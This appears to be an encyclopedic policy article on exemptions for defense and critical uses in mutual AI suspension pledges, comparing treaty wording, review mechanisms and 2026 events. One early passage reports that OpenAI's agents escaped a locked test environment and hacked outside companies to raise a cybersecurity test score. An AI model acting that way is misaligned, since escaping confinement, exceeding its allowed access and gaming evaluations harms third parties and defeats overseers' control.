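# National-security and critical-use exemptions in mutual AI suspension

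## Mutual AI suspension and the case for exemptions

A mutual AI suspension is a pledge by two or more parties, usually rival states or rival developers, to halt specified AI systems or activities as long as the others do the same. An exemption is a provision that lets a party continue an activity the suspension would otherwise halt. Armed forces and intelligence agencies are the obvious candidates for exemptions. Hospitals, power grids and water systems are the next candidates, on the grounds of critical use, which is civilian use that continues because stopping it would do serious harm.

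As of early December 2026, no mutual suspension appears to be in force. During 2026, however, companies that build frontier models (AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time) began to state the conditions under which they might slow down or stop. Exemptions have featured little in the main public statements. Exemptions matter because they determine how much AI a suspension stops, and because a party can cheat by presenting a forbidden activity as an exempt one.

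### What a suspension can halt

A pledge to "pause" AI could mean halting the training of new models, the use of deployed models, or AI research. These options have quite different consequences.

Developers train a model by running vast amounts of data through thousands of chips and adjusting the model as they go. A halt to training stops them from producing more advanced models but leaves every existing model available. OpenAI has paused its own training. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

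Halting deployed models affects users the same day, because the models stop answering requests. This happened in June 2026, when Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline worldwide for 18 days because of the US government. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) discusses the episode.

AI research, the search for better ways to build models, is the hardest of the three to restrict because researchers now do much of it with deployed models. *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, Anthropic, June 4, 2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. It also describes a recurring test in which Claude must speed up code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled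 person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speedups depend on how inefficient the starting code was, so they do not carry over to real training runs. Still, a suspension that stopped large training runs but left deployed models running would preserve most of this research capacity, and a party that used it well would resume training with better methods when the suspension ended.

A suspension also differs from "pacing", the term most of the 2026 statements use. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. Demand for exemptions is stronger under a suspension because the specified work stops rather than slows.

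### Why each halt depends on the others

Commentators usually describe the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer would rather everyone halt than everyone race, but each does best by continuing while the others halt, and worst by halting alone. Favaro and Clark wrote that whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead. A single laboratory could pause immediately, they wrote, but that would mostly change who the front-runner is.

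Anthropic's record shows how hard a one-sided promise is to keep. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). The company now attaches a condition to a promise it had made without any, which can be read as realism or as commercial convenience.

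The same logic holds between states, but unequal states face an extra difficulty. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, argues that past strategic arms treaties were made either between countries already at parity or when one side accepted a disadvantage because it could not win the competition. He cites estimates that American laboratories are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and reports that some US policymakers want to extend the lead to as much as two years before negotiating. A leader gives up more by halting than a follower does, at least if the follower could not have caught up anyway.

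Because each halt in a mutual suspension is conditional, each party considers what the other has left running when deciding whether to stay halted. By contrast, a government can exempt its own army from a purely domestic ban on an AI system without asking anyone.

### The case for exemptions

The case for exemptions starts from the possibility that some institutions may rely on AI systems they cannot quickly replace. Suppose a hospital uses a model for the first reading of its scans and has reassigned the radiologists who used to do that work. If the model were switched off, the hospital could not immediately return to its old way of working, and patients would wait longer or go undiagnosed in the meantime. A grid operator that uses a model to balance supply would face a similar problem if its engineers no longer practiced the manual procedures. How many hospitals and grids have become this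 reliant is an empirical question, and the case for exempting a particular system depends on how reliant its users are.

Cybersecurity is the clearest example for defense. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, the company's effort to find flaws in important software, and that the bottleneck in cyber defense has moved from finding flaws to patching them. A state that switched off such a model would leave the remaining flaws to criminals and to governments outside the pledge. Because this exposure would exist even if the rival kept its word, it is a better argument for an exemption than the general fear that the rival will cheat.

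Armed forces are also planning around AI. *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) describes a memorandum, signed on January 9, 2026, in which the US Secretary of Defense ordered the military to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The order suggests that the department would object to a pledge to switch off its AI systems, though it does not prove that the forces already rely on them. Governments may refuse to sign a suspension with no exemptions, so some exemption could be necessary to get any suspension at all.

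The strength of these arguments depends on which activity stops. If only training stops, the hospital can keep using its model to read scans. It might want permission for small updates, but it has no claim to a more capable successor. The case for an exemption is strong when deployed models must be shut down, because lives are then most directly at stake. Favaro and Clark want a pause partly to give alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend, time to catch up. But a blanket halt to research would stop the part of that work that involves running and modifying current models.

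Opponents of exemptions can accept all this and still object to how broad they usually are. Reliance on a system justifies keeping it on at its present level of capability, but not building a stronger one, and it may not justify keeping a frontier model on if an older, weaker model could do the job. This limit is harder to apply to the armed forces, because military planners judge need by a rival's capabilities, so a system that was sufficient last year can become insufficient without changing. Many frontier models are also general-purpose, so one copy can serve both an exempt use and a suspended one.

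### Four kinds of exemption

Exemptions differ in what they pick out: a user, a purpose, a facility or a period of time.

An exemption by user covers everything operated by a named body, usually the armed forces or the intelligence services. It can be written briefly and suits secretive institutions, which would only have to show who they are. But it is so broad that an exemption for a defense ministry would cover its payroll software as well as its missile defense. It also leaves unclear whether the ministry's contractors are exempt.

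An exemption by purpose covers a use, such as diagnosing patients or keeping the power grid stable, regardless of who carries it out. An exemption for alignment research would be of this kind. A purpose-based exemption fits the reason for exempting something more closely than a list of users does, so it can spare a hospital's diagnostic model and still suspend the AI the hospital uses for advertising. However, somebody has to establish what a model is being used for, and with a general-purpose model that can change from one request to the next.

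A third approach is to exempt specific sites. An exempt facility is a listed data center or other site where AI may keep running, while AI everywhere else must stop. Outsiders then know where to look, and they can treat a large AI data center that is not on the list as suspicious in itself. The list does not show them what happens inside an exempt facility.

Exemptions by time give users a wind-down period before the halt applies to them. The hospital, for instance, gets a year to bring back its radiologists. This is the only kind of exemption that gives users time to stop needing it, so it suits those who can phase out their reliance on AI. It does little for a defense ministry that expects to need AI for as long as it has rivals. Negotiators can combine the four kinds to make an exemption much narrower, such as "diagnostic models, in public hospitals, at registered sites, for twelve months"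 instead of "health".

### Exemption, withdrawal, violation and disguised defection

A party that runs AI during a suspension may be doing one of several things. Suppose two states pledge to halt all training of frontier models, except those that defend military networks.

A state that continues training a network-defense model within the agreed terms is using an exemption and keeping its pledge. If it instead gives the required notice, leaves the agreement, and trains without restriction, it has withdrawn. Its rival loses the benefit of the halt but knows the halt has ended and can resume training too. If the state stays in the agreement but announces a forbidden training run, perhaps citing a provocation, it commits an open violation. The rival again knows what happened, and the dispute is about how to respond.

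Disguised defection means breaking the pledge while claiming the forbidden activity is exempt. In the example, the state trains a general frontier model in its cyber command's data center and reports the work as network defense. The rival sees a large training run where it expected one, so it cannot easily tell whether the run breaks the pledge.

Disguised defection differs from plain concealment, in which a party trains a model at a secret site and hopes nobody finds it. A party caught concealing a run has no innocent explanation, but one that disguises its run can claim that the exemption covers it. Not every disputed use is a defection, since two governments can honestly disagree about whether using a model to probe foreign networks for weaknesses counts as "defending" one's own.

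### Where things stand in December 2026

The nearest thing to an offer of mutual suspension came in the June post by Favaro and Clark for the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm on the effects of AI. They expected that Anthropic would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. The offer requires several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions, and a way to check that they have stopped. Favaro and Clark worried that a bad actor could use a coordinated slowdown "to jump ahead in secret", and noted that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. They cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a Cold War agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, as proof that verification can work, but added that such regimes took decades to build.

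Favaro and Clark also wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. They did not include what may keep running, and they neither proposed nor ruled out exemptions for defense or critical uses anywhere in the post. This omission is relevant to their worry about someone jumping ahead, since an exemption is one way to do so without much secrecy.

The offer met suspicion, including in China, whose laboratories would have to join. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock-market listing just days earlier, at a valuation near $1 trillion. The timing is weak evidence of whether the offer was sincere, but a Chinese developer asked to halt first would have reason to raise it.

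On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi reprinted the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counted 1,224 signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause. The statement is a few short paragraphs long and does not mention defense or critical uses.

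The heads of the companies went further on September 12. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the rate at which developers improve their models. He proposed outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and that Elon Musk, whose company also builds frontier models, wrote "Dario is right".

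None of this was a call for suspension. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and his summary of the three steps includes no exemption for defense or critical uses. His ideas for an international deal do leave room for military strength. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he ranked a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, as the most feasible agreement, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself as much harder. He compared the speed limit to Cold War caps on missiles, which preserved each country's deterrent. Such a cap lets both sides keep a limited amount of what it restricts, so neither needs a special exemption to stay armed.

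By November Amodei had become more explicit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build it first, and proposed legislation that would include speed limits. This fits poorly with the conditional offer his company had made in June, and a government seeking a partner for a mutual suspension could fairly ask which position holds.

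The US government has preferred voluntary safeguards. On September 29 President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord does not halt any AI work, and Mahmood objects that it also leaves out autonomous weapons and does not legally compel the signatories to act. Leaving weapons out of an agreement limits its scope rather than creating an exemption, because no rule applied to them in the first place, but the practical result is much the same for a rival monitoring those weapons.

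The most prominent step between governments is the understanding that Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping reached in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work.

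Unlike the company statements, the understanding deals with defense directly. It governs how armed forces use AI but suspends nothing, so it has no exemption for defense. Under its terms, both militaries could train larger models and deploy them more widely, provided that a person takes part in the decisions it covers. Bessent saw no conflict between the understanding and the race, and said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead.

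## How exemptions are worded and who decides what qualifies

The statements and understandings of 2026 contain no draft exemption, so the evidence on wording comes from other texts. European lawmakers have left defense out of two sets of AI rules, and researchers have drafted a treaty to halt the most advanced AI. Much older treaties on trade and whaling contain exemptions that governments later disputed before judges. The drafters of all these texts made four choices, sometimes by saying nothing: what is exempt, who decides whether an activity qualifies, whether the party must declare it, and whether anyone can review the decision.

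### Four drafting choices

Suppose a government has joined a mutual suspension that halts both frontier training and the use of deployed frontier models. Its defense ministry runs one general-purpose model in its own data center. The model plans army logistics and reads scans for military hospitals during the day, then writes exercises for training a more capable successor at night.

A clause that exempts the ministry as a user lets all of this continue, along with the training of the successor. A clause that exempts national defense as a purpose clearly covers the logistics. Whether it covers the scans is debatable, and whether it covers the night work depends on what the successor is for, which only the ministry knows. Drafters can also exempt a system, such as one named version of a model. The ministry could then use that version for anything, but it could not train or run the successor.

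A few words can greatly widen or narrow an exemption. "Exclusively for defense" excludes a model that has any other use. "Related to defense" covers nearly everything a defense ministry does, and "necessary for defense" gives a rival grounds to ask whether an older model would do the job.

Who decides matters most in debatable cases. Under a self-judging clause, the party invoking the exemption decides whether it meets the conditions. The ministry's lawyers would presumably conclude that military hospitals are part of defense, and the scans would continue. If the clause required the rival's consent, the scans would stop until the rival gave it.

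A duty to declare exempt activities changes what is lawful only if the exemption depends on the declaration. If it does, an undeclared activity breaks the pledge whatever its purpose, so a rival can prove a violation without proving intent. Outside review comes after a government has acted, but a government that expects it has a reason to avoid interpreting the exemption in ways it could not defend, provided the reviewers can rule while the ruling still matters.

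### Three AI texts compared

The EU AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI. The Council of Europe, a separate human-rights organization with 46 member states, has written a convention on AI and human rights. Both regulate AI without suspending it, so they show how governments word a defense exclusion when little depends on a rival's reaction. The third text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is a draft treaty that would suspend work toward AI far more capable than people at every mental task. No government has adopted it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects such an AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods.

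| Text | What is exempt | Who decides | Must a party declare exempt uses? | Who can review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) and recital 24 | Systems "exclusively" for military, defense or national security purposes; the military use of a mixed-use system | The text names nobody, so the user judges first | No | Courts, including the EU's own |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 3 | Activities "related to" national security interests; all matters of national defense | Each state | No | No international body; each state sets up its own oversight |
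| MIRI draft | Monitored use of existing models; small training runs; special permissions, for example for medical technology; no general military exemption | A technical body, with a US and a Chinese veto | Yes, for larger training runs and chip clusters | A council on which the US and China each hold a veto |

### "Exclusively" in the EU AI Act

*Article 2* of the act excludes AI systems "where and in so far" someone sells or uses them exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, regardless of what type of entity does so. ECNL (2022), a civil-society group that works on nonprofit law, had objected that an earlier draft left unclear whether it covered systems that private firms built on their own initiative to sell to armed forces, and whether "military" included peacekeeping. The final text's reference to entities settled the first question by excluding those firms'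 systems too, but the text does not define "military".

Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, the official explanation of the clause, covers mixed use. If someone uses a military system for civilian, humanitarian or policing purposes, even temporarily, the act applies to that use. If a company sells one system for both military and civilian purposes, the act applies to the system and the company must comply. Armed forces can still use that system, or a purely civilian product, for defense outside the act. The word "exclusively" therefore stops a company from escaping the civilian rules by finding a military customer, but it does not limit what the military can use.

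That compromise works for product regulation because a product can meet safety standards and still serve an army. Under a suspension, a model is either running or not, so negotiators who borrowed the word would have to choose between two readings. On a strict reading, every mixed-use model must be shut down, including any that armies rent from commercial developers, and defense ministries would be very unlikely to sign that. On the recital's reading, the model keeps running and only its civilian users lose access. That leaves the frontier model, its chips and its engineers in place, which is most of what a rival wanted halted.

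Another exclusion in Article 2 would weaken a suspension even more. The act does not apply to research, testing or development on an AI system or model before it reaches the market, though it does cover testing in real-world conditions. This exclusion is normal in a law about products, but in a pledge to halt training it would exempt the training of every new model, without anyone having to claim a defense purpose.

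It is also hard to tell what counts as "national security". The act covers AI for public security, such as policing, and excludes AI for national security, but a counter-terrorism system could plausibly be either. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog, stresses this difficulty and argues that the exception contradicts earlier EU case law. In 2020, in a case brought by the campaign group Privacy International, the EU's Court of Justice held that a government cannot exempt a measure from EU law merely by citing national security. A future ruling could narrow the exception in the same way. Legislators have shown no wish to narrow it themselves. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote other parts of Article 2 in July but left the military exclusion unchanged.

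The EU can leave the boundary of its exemption vague because its member states already accept a common court. Rival powers in a mutual suspension would have no such court unless they created one.

### The Council of Europe's two exclusions

The Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) treats national security and national defense differently. A state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests, but those activities should be consistent with international law, including human-rights law, and respect the state's democratic institutions. Matters relating to national defense fall outside the convention without any such condition.

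The European Commission (2025) traces the defense exclusion to the Council of Europe's founding statute, which puts all defense matters outside the organization's remit. The exclusion's breadth therefore reflects that limit and is little guide to how much military AI a treaty should exempt. A suspension agreement that copied the wording would be equally broad without the same legal reason for it.

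*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) calls the security provision a "blanket exemption" and notes that, according to the official explanatory report, it applies to any type of entity. The exemption could therefore cover a private contractor as well as a spy agency. However, the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) states that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the convention, so this point is open to argument.

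ECNL (2023) argued during the negotiations that existing human-rights treaties allow states to restrict rights for national security only where the restriction is set out in law, necessary and proportionate. A reviewer can check a restriction against those criteria. The convention's condition is weaker because it reminds states of duties they already have under other law and does not require the exemption to be necessary. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* attributes the exclusions to the need to satisfy many nations at once, which is probably right.

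The reporting rules leave another gap. Each state must report how it applies the convention to covered activities, but it need not tell the others which systems it has decided to exempt. This may be tolerable in a human-rights treaty, since a state's protection of its own citizens does not usually depend on other states protecting theirs. In a mutual suspension, however, each party's restraint depends on knowing what its rival has left running.

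### What the MIRI draft leaves running

The draft by Scher and colleagues instead mostly restricts the creation of new models and barely addresses the use of existing ones. It sets its limits in floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a chip performs. It forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of an existing model above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs are unrestricted. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in 2025, so the ban starts below the level that leading developers had already reached.

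Existing models may keep running under monitoring. Owners must place any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility, where inspectors check that the chips are running old models and not training new ones. If the inspectors cannot be sure, the chips must be shut off. A hospital that reads scans with an existing model therefore needs no exemption, so nobody has to decide whether its use is critical.

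The same permission extends to armed forces. No article exempts them from the limits on training, and none prohibits them from using existing models for targeting, intelligence or anything else. But the technical body that runs the agreement may inspect sites that are sensitive for national security less intrusively, with more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, but insist that somebody must still verify these sites. They also concede that different treatment could weaken the agreement if parties see it as unfair.

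Leaving old models alone is safe only if they cannot do much to build new ones. Scher and colleagues thought this was true in August 2025, when existing AIs did not obviously seem able to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. They also wrote that once AI could substantially automate AI development, controls would have to cover how models are used. Judging by Anthropic's figures on Claude's coding and research work in spring 2026, developers are now much closer to that point and may have reached it. A version written today would have to restrict some uses of existing models, which would revive the arguments over exemptions that the 2025 draft avoids.

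Under the draft, the technical body may authorize training runs, even above the 10²⁴ limit, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. MIRI's *Summary* describes these as specialized runs, such as those for narrow safety or medical purposes. The list does not include defense. A government could try to get a defensive system approved under "other activities", but the United States and China can each veto any permission, so either would need the other's agreement.

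*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the decision to two-thirds of a 15-member council, with no veto. Ten votes could approve a run that one superpower considered a threat. A veto suits a conditional pledge better because each party controls what the other may add, but it also lets either government hold up a harmless medical model over an unrelated dispute.

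The draft also addresses disguised defection by presuming that any unauthorized development above the limits aims at superintelligence. In the earlier example of a state that trains a frontier model in its cyber command and reports it as network defense, the rival would need to show only the size of the run and the lack of approval, not what the model was for.

The draft is much weaker on how complaints are resolved. A party that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The matter then goes to an executive council that acts by consensus and initially has only two members, the United States and China. Either government can therefore block a finding against itself or a short-notice inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services and the "protective actions" the draft permits, which range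 from sanctions to military strikes.

Withdrawal also depends on self-judgment. A party may leave on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Scher and colleagues took this formula from arms-control treaties but added that a departing state must give up its large chip clusters or render them inoperable. It is doubtful that a nuclear-armed state would comply.

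### Self-judging clauses in trade law

The best-known self-judging clause is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the 1947 treaty that is now part of World Trade Organization (WTO) law. It lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials, the arms trade or military supplies, or if the government takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". A separate paragraph lets a government withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to those interests.

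For most of the treaty's history, no panel of judges ruled on what these words required, and governments decided for themselves whether they complied. They usually showed restraint, with some odd exceptions. In 1975, Sweden restricted imports of shoes and boots, arguing that the decline of its footwear industry threatened its emergency planning for economic defense. Other governments complained, and Sweden dropped most of the quotas in 1977.

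The first ruling came in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. After its relations with Ukraine collapsed in 2014, Russia restricted the passage of Ukrainian goods across its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Ukraine complained to the WTO in September 2016. Russia replied that it had invoked Article XXI and that the panel had no jurisdiction to go further. The United States, a third party to the case, also argued that a panel could not review such a claim.

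The panel disagreed in April 2019. It held that the words "which it considers" let a government decide for itself what is necessary, but that judges can determine, as a matter of fact, whether a war or emergency exists. It described an emergency as a situation of armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability engulfing or surrounding a state. Governments also have to act in good faith. They must explain which essential interest is at stake, in more detail the further the situation is from war, and the measure must be at least plausible as a way of protecting that interest.

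Russia won on this test because the panel found that the conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency and that the transit restrictions were not implausible as a response. A year later Saudi Arabia partly lost on the same test. It had broken off relations with Qatar, and a panel accepted that this was an emergency. But Saudi Arabia had also failed to prosecute a pirate broadcaster that was stealing a Qatari company's sports coverage, and the panel saw no connection between that failure and protecting Saudi security.

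In March 2018 the United States imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminum, saying that imports threatened industries its national security depended on. In December 2022 World Trade Organization panels ruled on complaints from China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. The United States had argued that a panel could only note that it had invoked Article XXI, the security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. The panels instead examined the situation and concluded that a worldwide glut of metal was not an emergency in international relations.

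The tariffs stayed in place. The United States rejected the rulings, repeating that a WTO panel has no authority to second-guess a member's judgment of its own security. In January 2023 it appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States was blocking the appointment of new members. The rulings cannot take effect while the appeal is pending.

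American negotiators had also written this point into their treaties. A footnote in the trade agreement that the United States signed with Peru in 2006 provides that if a party invokes the security exception, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies". The tribunal still has a formal role under such a clause, but it can reach only one finding. So whether outsiders can review a government's use of a self-judging clause depends heavily on how the clause is worded. Article XXI was open to review because it tied the government's judgment to events that others could observe. An AI exemption for "any activity a party considers necessary for its security" names no such events, so a panel would have almost nothing to examine.

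### Scientific whaling

Governments have used a self-judging exemption for decades under the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, signed in 1946. Article VIII allows any member government to permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government sets the number and the conditions as it "thinks fit", and no other limit in the convention applies to those whales. It must report the permits to the International Whaling Commission, the treaty's governing body. The commission's rules also require it to submit proposed permits to the scientific committee, which can comment on them but cannot refuse them.

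The exemption became important when the commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982. Japan ended its commercial hunt in the Antarctic after the 1986–87 season and began a research program there the following season. Its ships killed more than 6,700 minke whales under that program over 18 years. A second program, JARPA II, began in 2005 with annual targets of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. The meat was sold in Japan, as the convention allows.

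Australia sued Japan in the International Court of Justice in May 2010, and in March 2014 the court ruled by twelve votes to four that the JARPA II permits fell outside Article VIII. Japan could decide whether to issue permits and on what terms, but whether the killing was for purposes of scientific research could not depend simply on Japan's own perception. The court asked whether the program's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated scientific objectives.

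This let the judges avoid the question of motive. They accepted that JARPA II could broadly count as scientific research, and they held that selling meat to fund the work did not by itself disqualify it. They then compared the program's design with how Japan carried it out. Japan had given little serious thought to nonlethal methods and had not properly explained why it needed 850 minke whales when the previous program had used about half as many. The fleet caught 853 minke whales in the first season but only 103 in 2012–13. It caught 18 fin whales in seven seasons and no humpbacks. Protests at sea accounted for part of the shortfall, yet Japan never revised the research objectives that had supposedly required the larger numbers. The program had killed about 3,600 minke whales, and the judges found its scientific output limited.

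Japan obeyed the ruling and killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. In October 2015 it stopped accepting the court's jurisdiction over disputes about living resources of the sea. Two months later its ships returned to the Antarctic with a new research plan to kill 333 minke whales a year, even though an expert panel convened by the commission had found that the proposal did not demonstrate a need to kill them. The fleet took 333 in each of the next four seasons. Japan left the convention in June 2019, gave up Antarctic whaling, and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

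Review cut the catch to less than half the JARPA II target but did not end the practice. It also made the exemption less useful as cover, and Japan eventually chose to hunt commercially in the open. A similar outcome would be mixed for parties to an AI suspension, because the halt would end but they would know that it had.

### What review could do for an AI pledge

The court's method in the whaling case would transfer to AI fairly well. Judges could compare a model's stated purpose with the amount of compute, the training data and the tests the developers ran, without having to decide whether the government sincerely believed the model was for network defense. Just as the whaling program's organizers could not explain why they needed 850 whales, a government would struggle to explain why a model meant to spot intrusions needed training on the scale of a general frontier model, with data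 on law and chemistry.

That comparison depends on evidence, which was unusually good for whaling because Japan published its plans, targets and catches. A defense ministry would want to keep the equivalent figures secret, and a clause like Article XXI's paragraph on information would entitle it to. If reviewers had power over exemptions but no right to the underlying records, they would have to judge plausibility from the ministry's own summary.

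Jurisdiction is another obstacle. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, during a case Nicaragua had brought against it, and the People's Republic of China has never given it. A suspension agreement between them would have to create a tribunal or name an existing one, and both governments would have to agree to be bound by its rulings before they knew what the disputes would be about.

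Even a court willing to review an exemption may rule too late. The transit case took two years and seven months from complaint to ruling, the whaling case three years and ten months, and China's steel case four years and eight months. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level of capability has been falling threefold each year. Over the length of the whaling case, that trend would cut the requirement by a factor of about 67. A model that took 10²⁴ operations to train when the complaint was filed would take around 1.5 × 10²² by the time of the ruling, barely above the level at which the MIRI draft begins monitoring. A real suspension of research should slow the trend, but a party using its exemption to continue that research would be the one to benefit.

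Courts can issue interim orders faster than final rulings. The International Court of Justice sometimes orders provisional measures within weeks, but Australia did not request any, and Japan's fleet kept whaling while the judges deliberated. Russia's restrictions and the American tariffs also stayed in force throughout their cases. When a disputed activity can continue until a ruling, delay favors the party claiming the exemption. Scher and colleagues reverse this for larger training runs by requiring both sets of inspectors to approve them in writing before they begin. Delay then hurts the government that wants the exemption, so it has good reason to hand over its evidence quickly.

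## Which AI systems keep running: two suspensions in 2026

The wording of an exemption determines which systems may keep running, but it says little about how much AI a suspension stops. The number of systems switched off is the easiest figure to publish, but it can be badly misleading. In 2026 the US government imposed two partial suspensions, both on Anthropic. It banned the company's models from federal agencies, and it later issued an export order that led Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide. In each case some users kept access or regained it well before others.

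### Three measures of coverage

A hypothetical country has 100 AI systems. Ninety-five are small and use one unit each of compute, the capacity used to train or run AI, measured in chips or operations. The other five are equally capable frontier systems that use 40 units each. The country joins a mutual suspension but exempts four of the frontier systems, two for its armed forces and two for its power grid.

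Its government can truthfully announce that it has suspended 96% of its AI systems. Those systems account for only 135 of 295 units of compute, or about 46%. The highest capability in operation has not fallen, because four systems as capable as any the country had before are still running. Other exemptions would give quite different results.

| What is exempt | Systems suspended | Compute suspended | Most capable system still running |
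|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | None |
| Four frontier systems | 96% | 46% | Frontier |
| One frontier system | 99% | 86% | Frontier |
| All 95 small systems | 5% | 68% | Small |

The exemption for every small system is the only one in the table that takes frontier capability out of use, and a rival that fears being overtaken would much prefer it. But it would look like a sham in a press release, because only 5% of systems would stop.

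Compute is a better guide than the number of systems, but it can also mislead. A country that exempts one frontier system suspends 86% of its compute but keeps running a system as capable as its best. The compute figure also assumes that the freed chips stay idle. When four frontier systems are exempt, the suspension frees 135 units of compute. If the government gives those units to the exempt systems, each grows from 40 units to almost 74. The country then uses as much compute as before while reporting that 96% of its systems are off.

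The third measure, highest capability, is the hardest to define because a model can be the best in the world at finding software flaws and no better than its predecessor at reading scans. Negotiators would have to decide which abilities count, and for a pledge between rivals those are probably the abilities each side fears in the other.

### The federal ban on Claude

Claude was already in military use when the first dispute began. The Pentagon had awarded contracts to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in July 2025, and Claude reached classified networks through a partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis contractor. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026), US special forces used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic then asked for binding guarantees that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans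 or in fully autonomous lethal weapons. On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline for the company to drop these restrictions, and Anthropic refused.

On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. PBS reported that most had to stop immediately, but that the Pentagon got six months to phase out software already embedded in military platforms. *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Taft, describes the phase-out as applying to existing deployments in general, so some civilian agencies may have had longer than PBS suggested.

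Hegseth announced the same day that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. His post, quoted in WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*, also said that Anthropic would continue to provide its services to his department. The formal letters followed on March 3, and Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had received this designation before.

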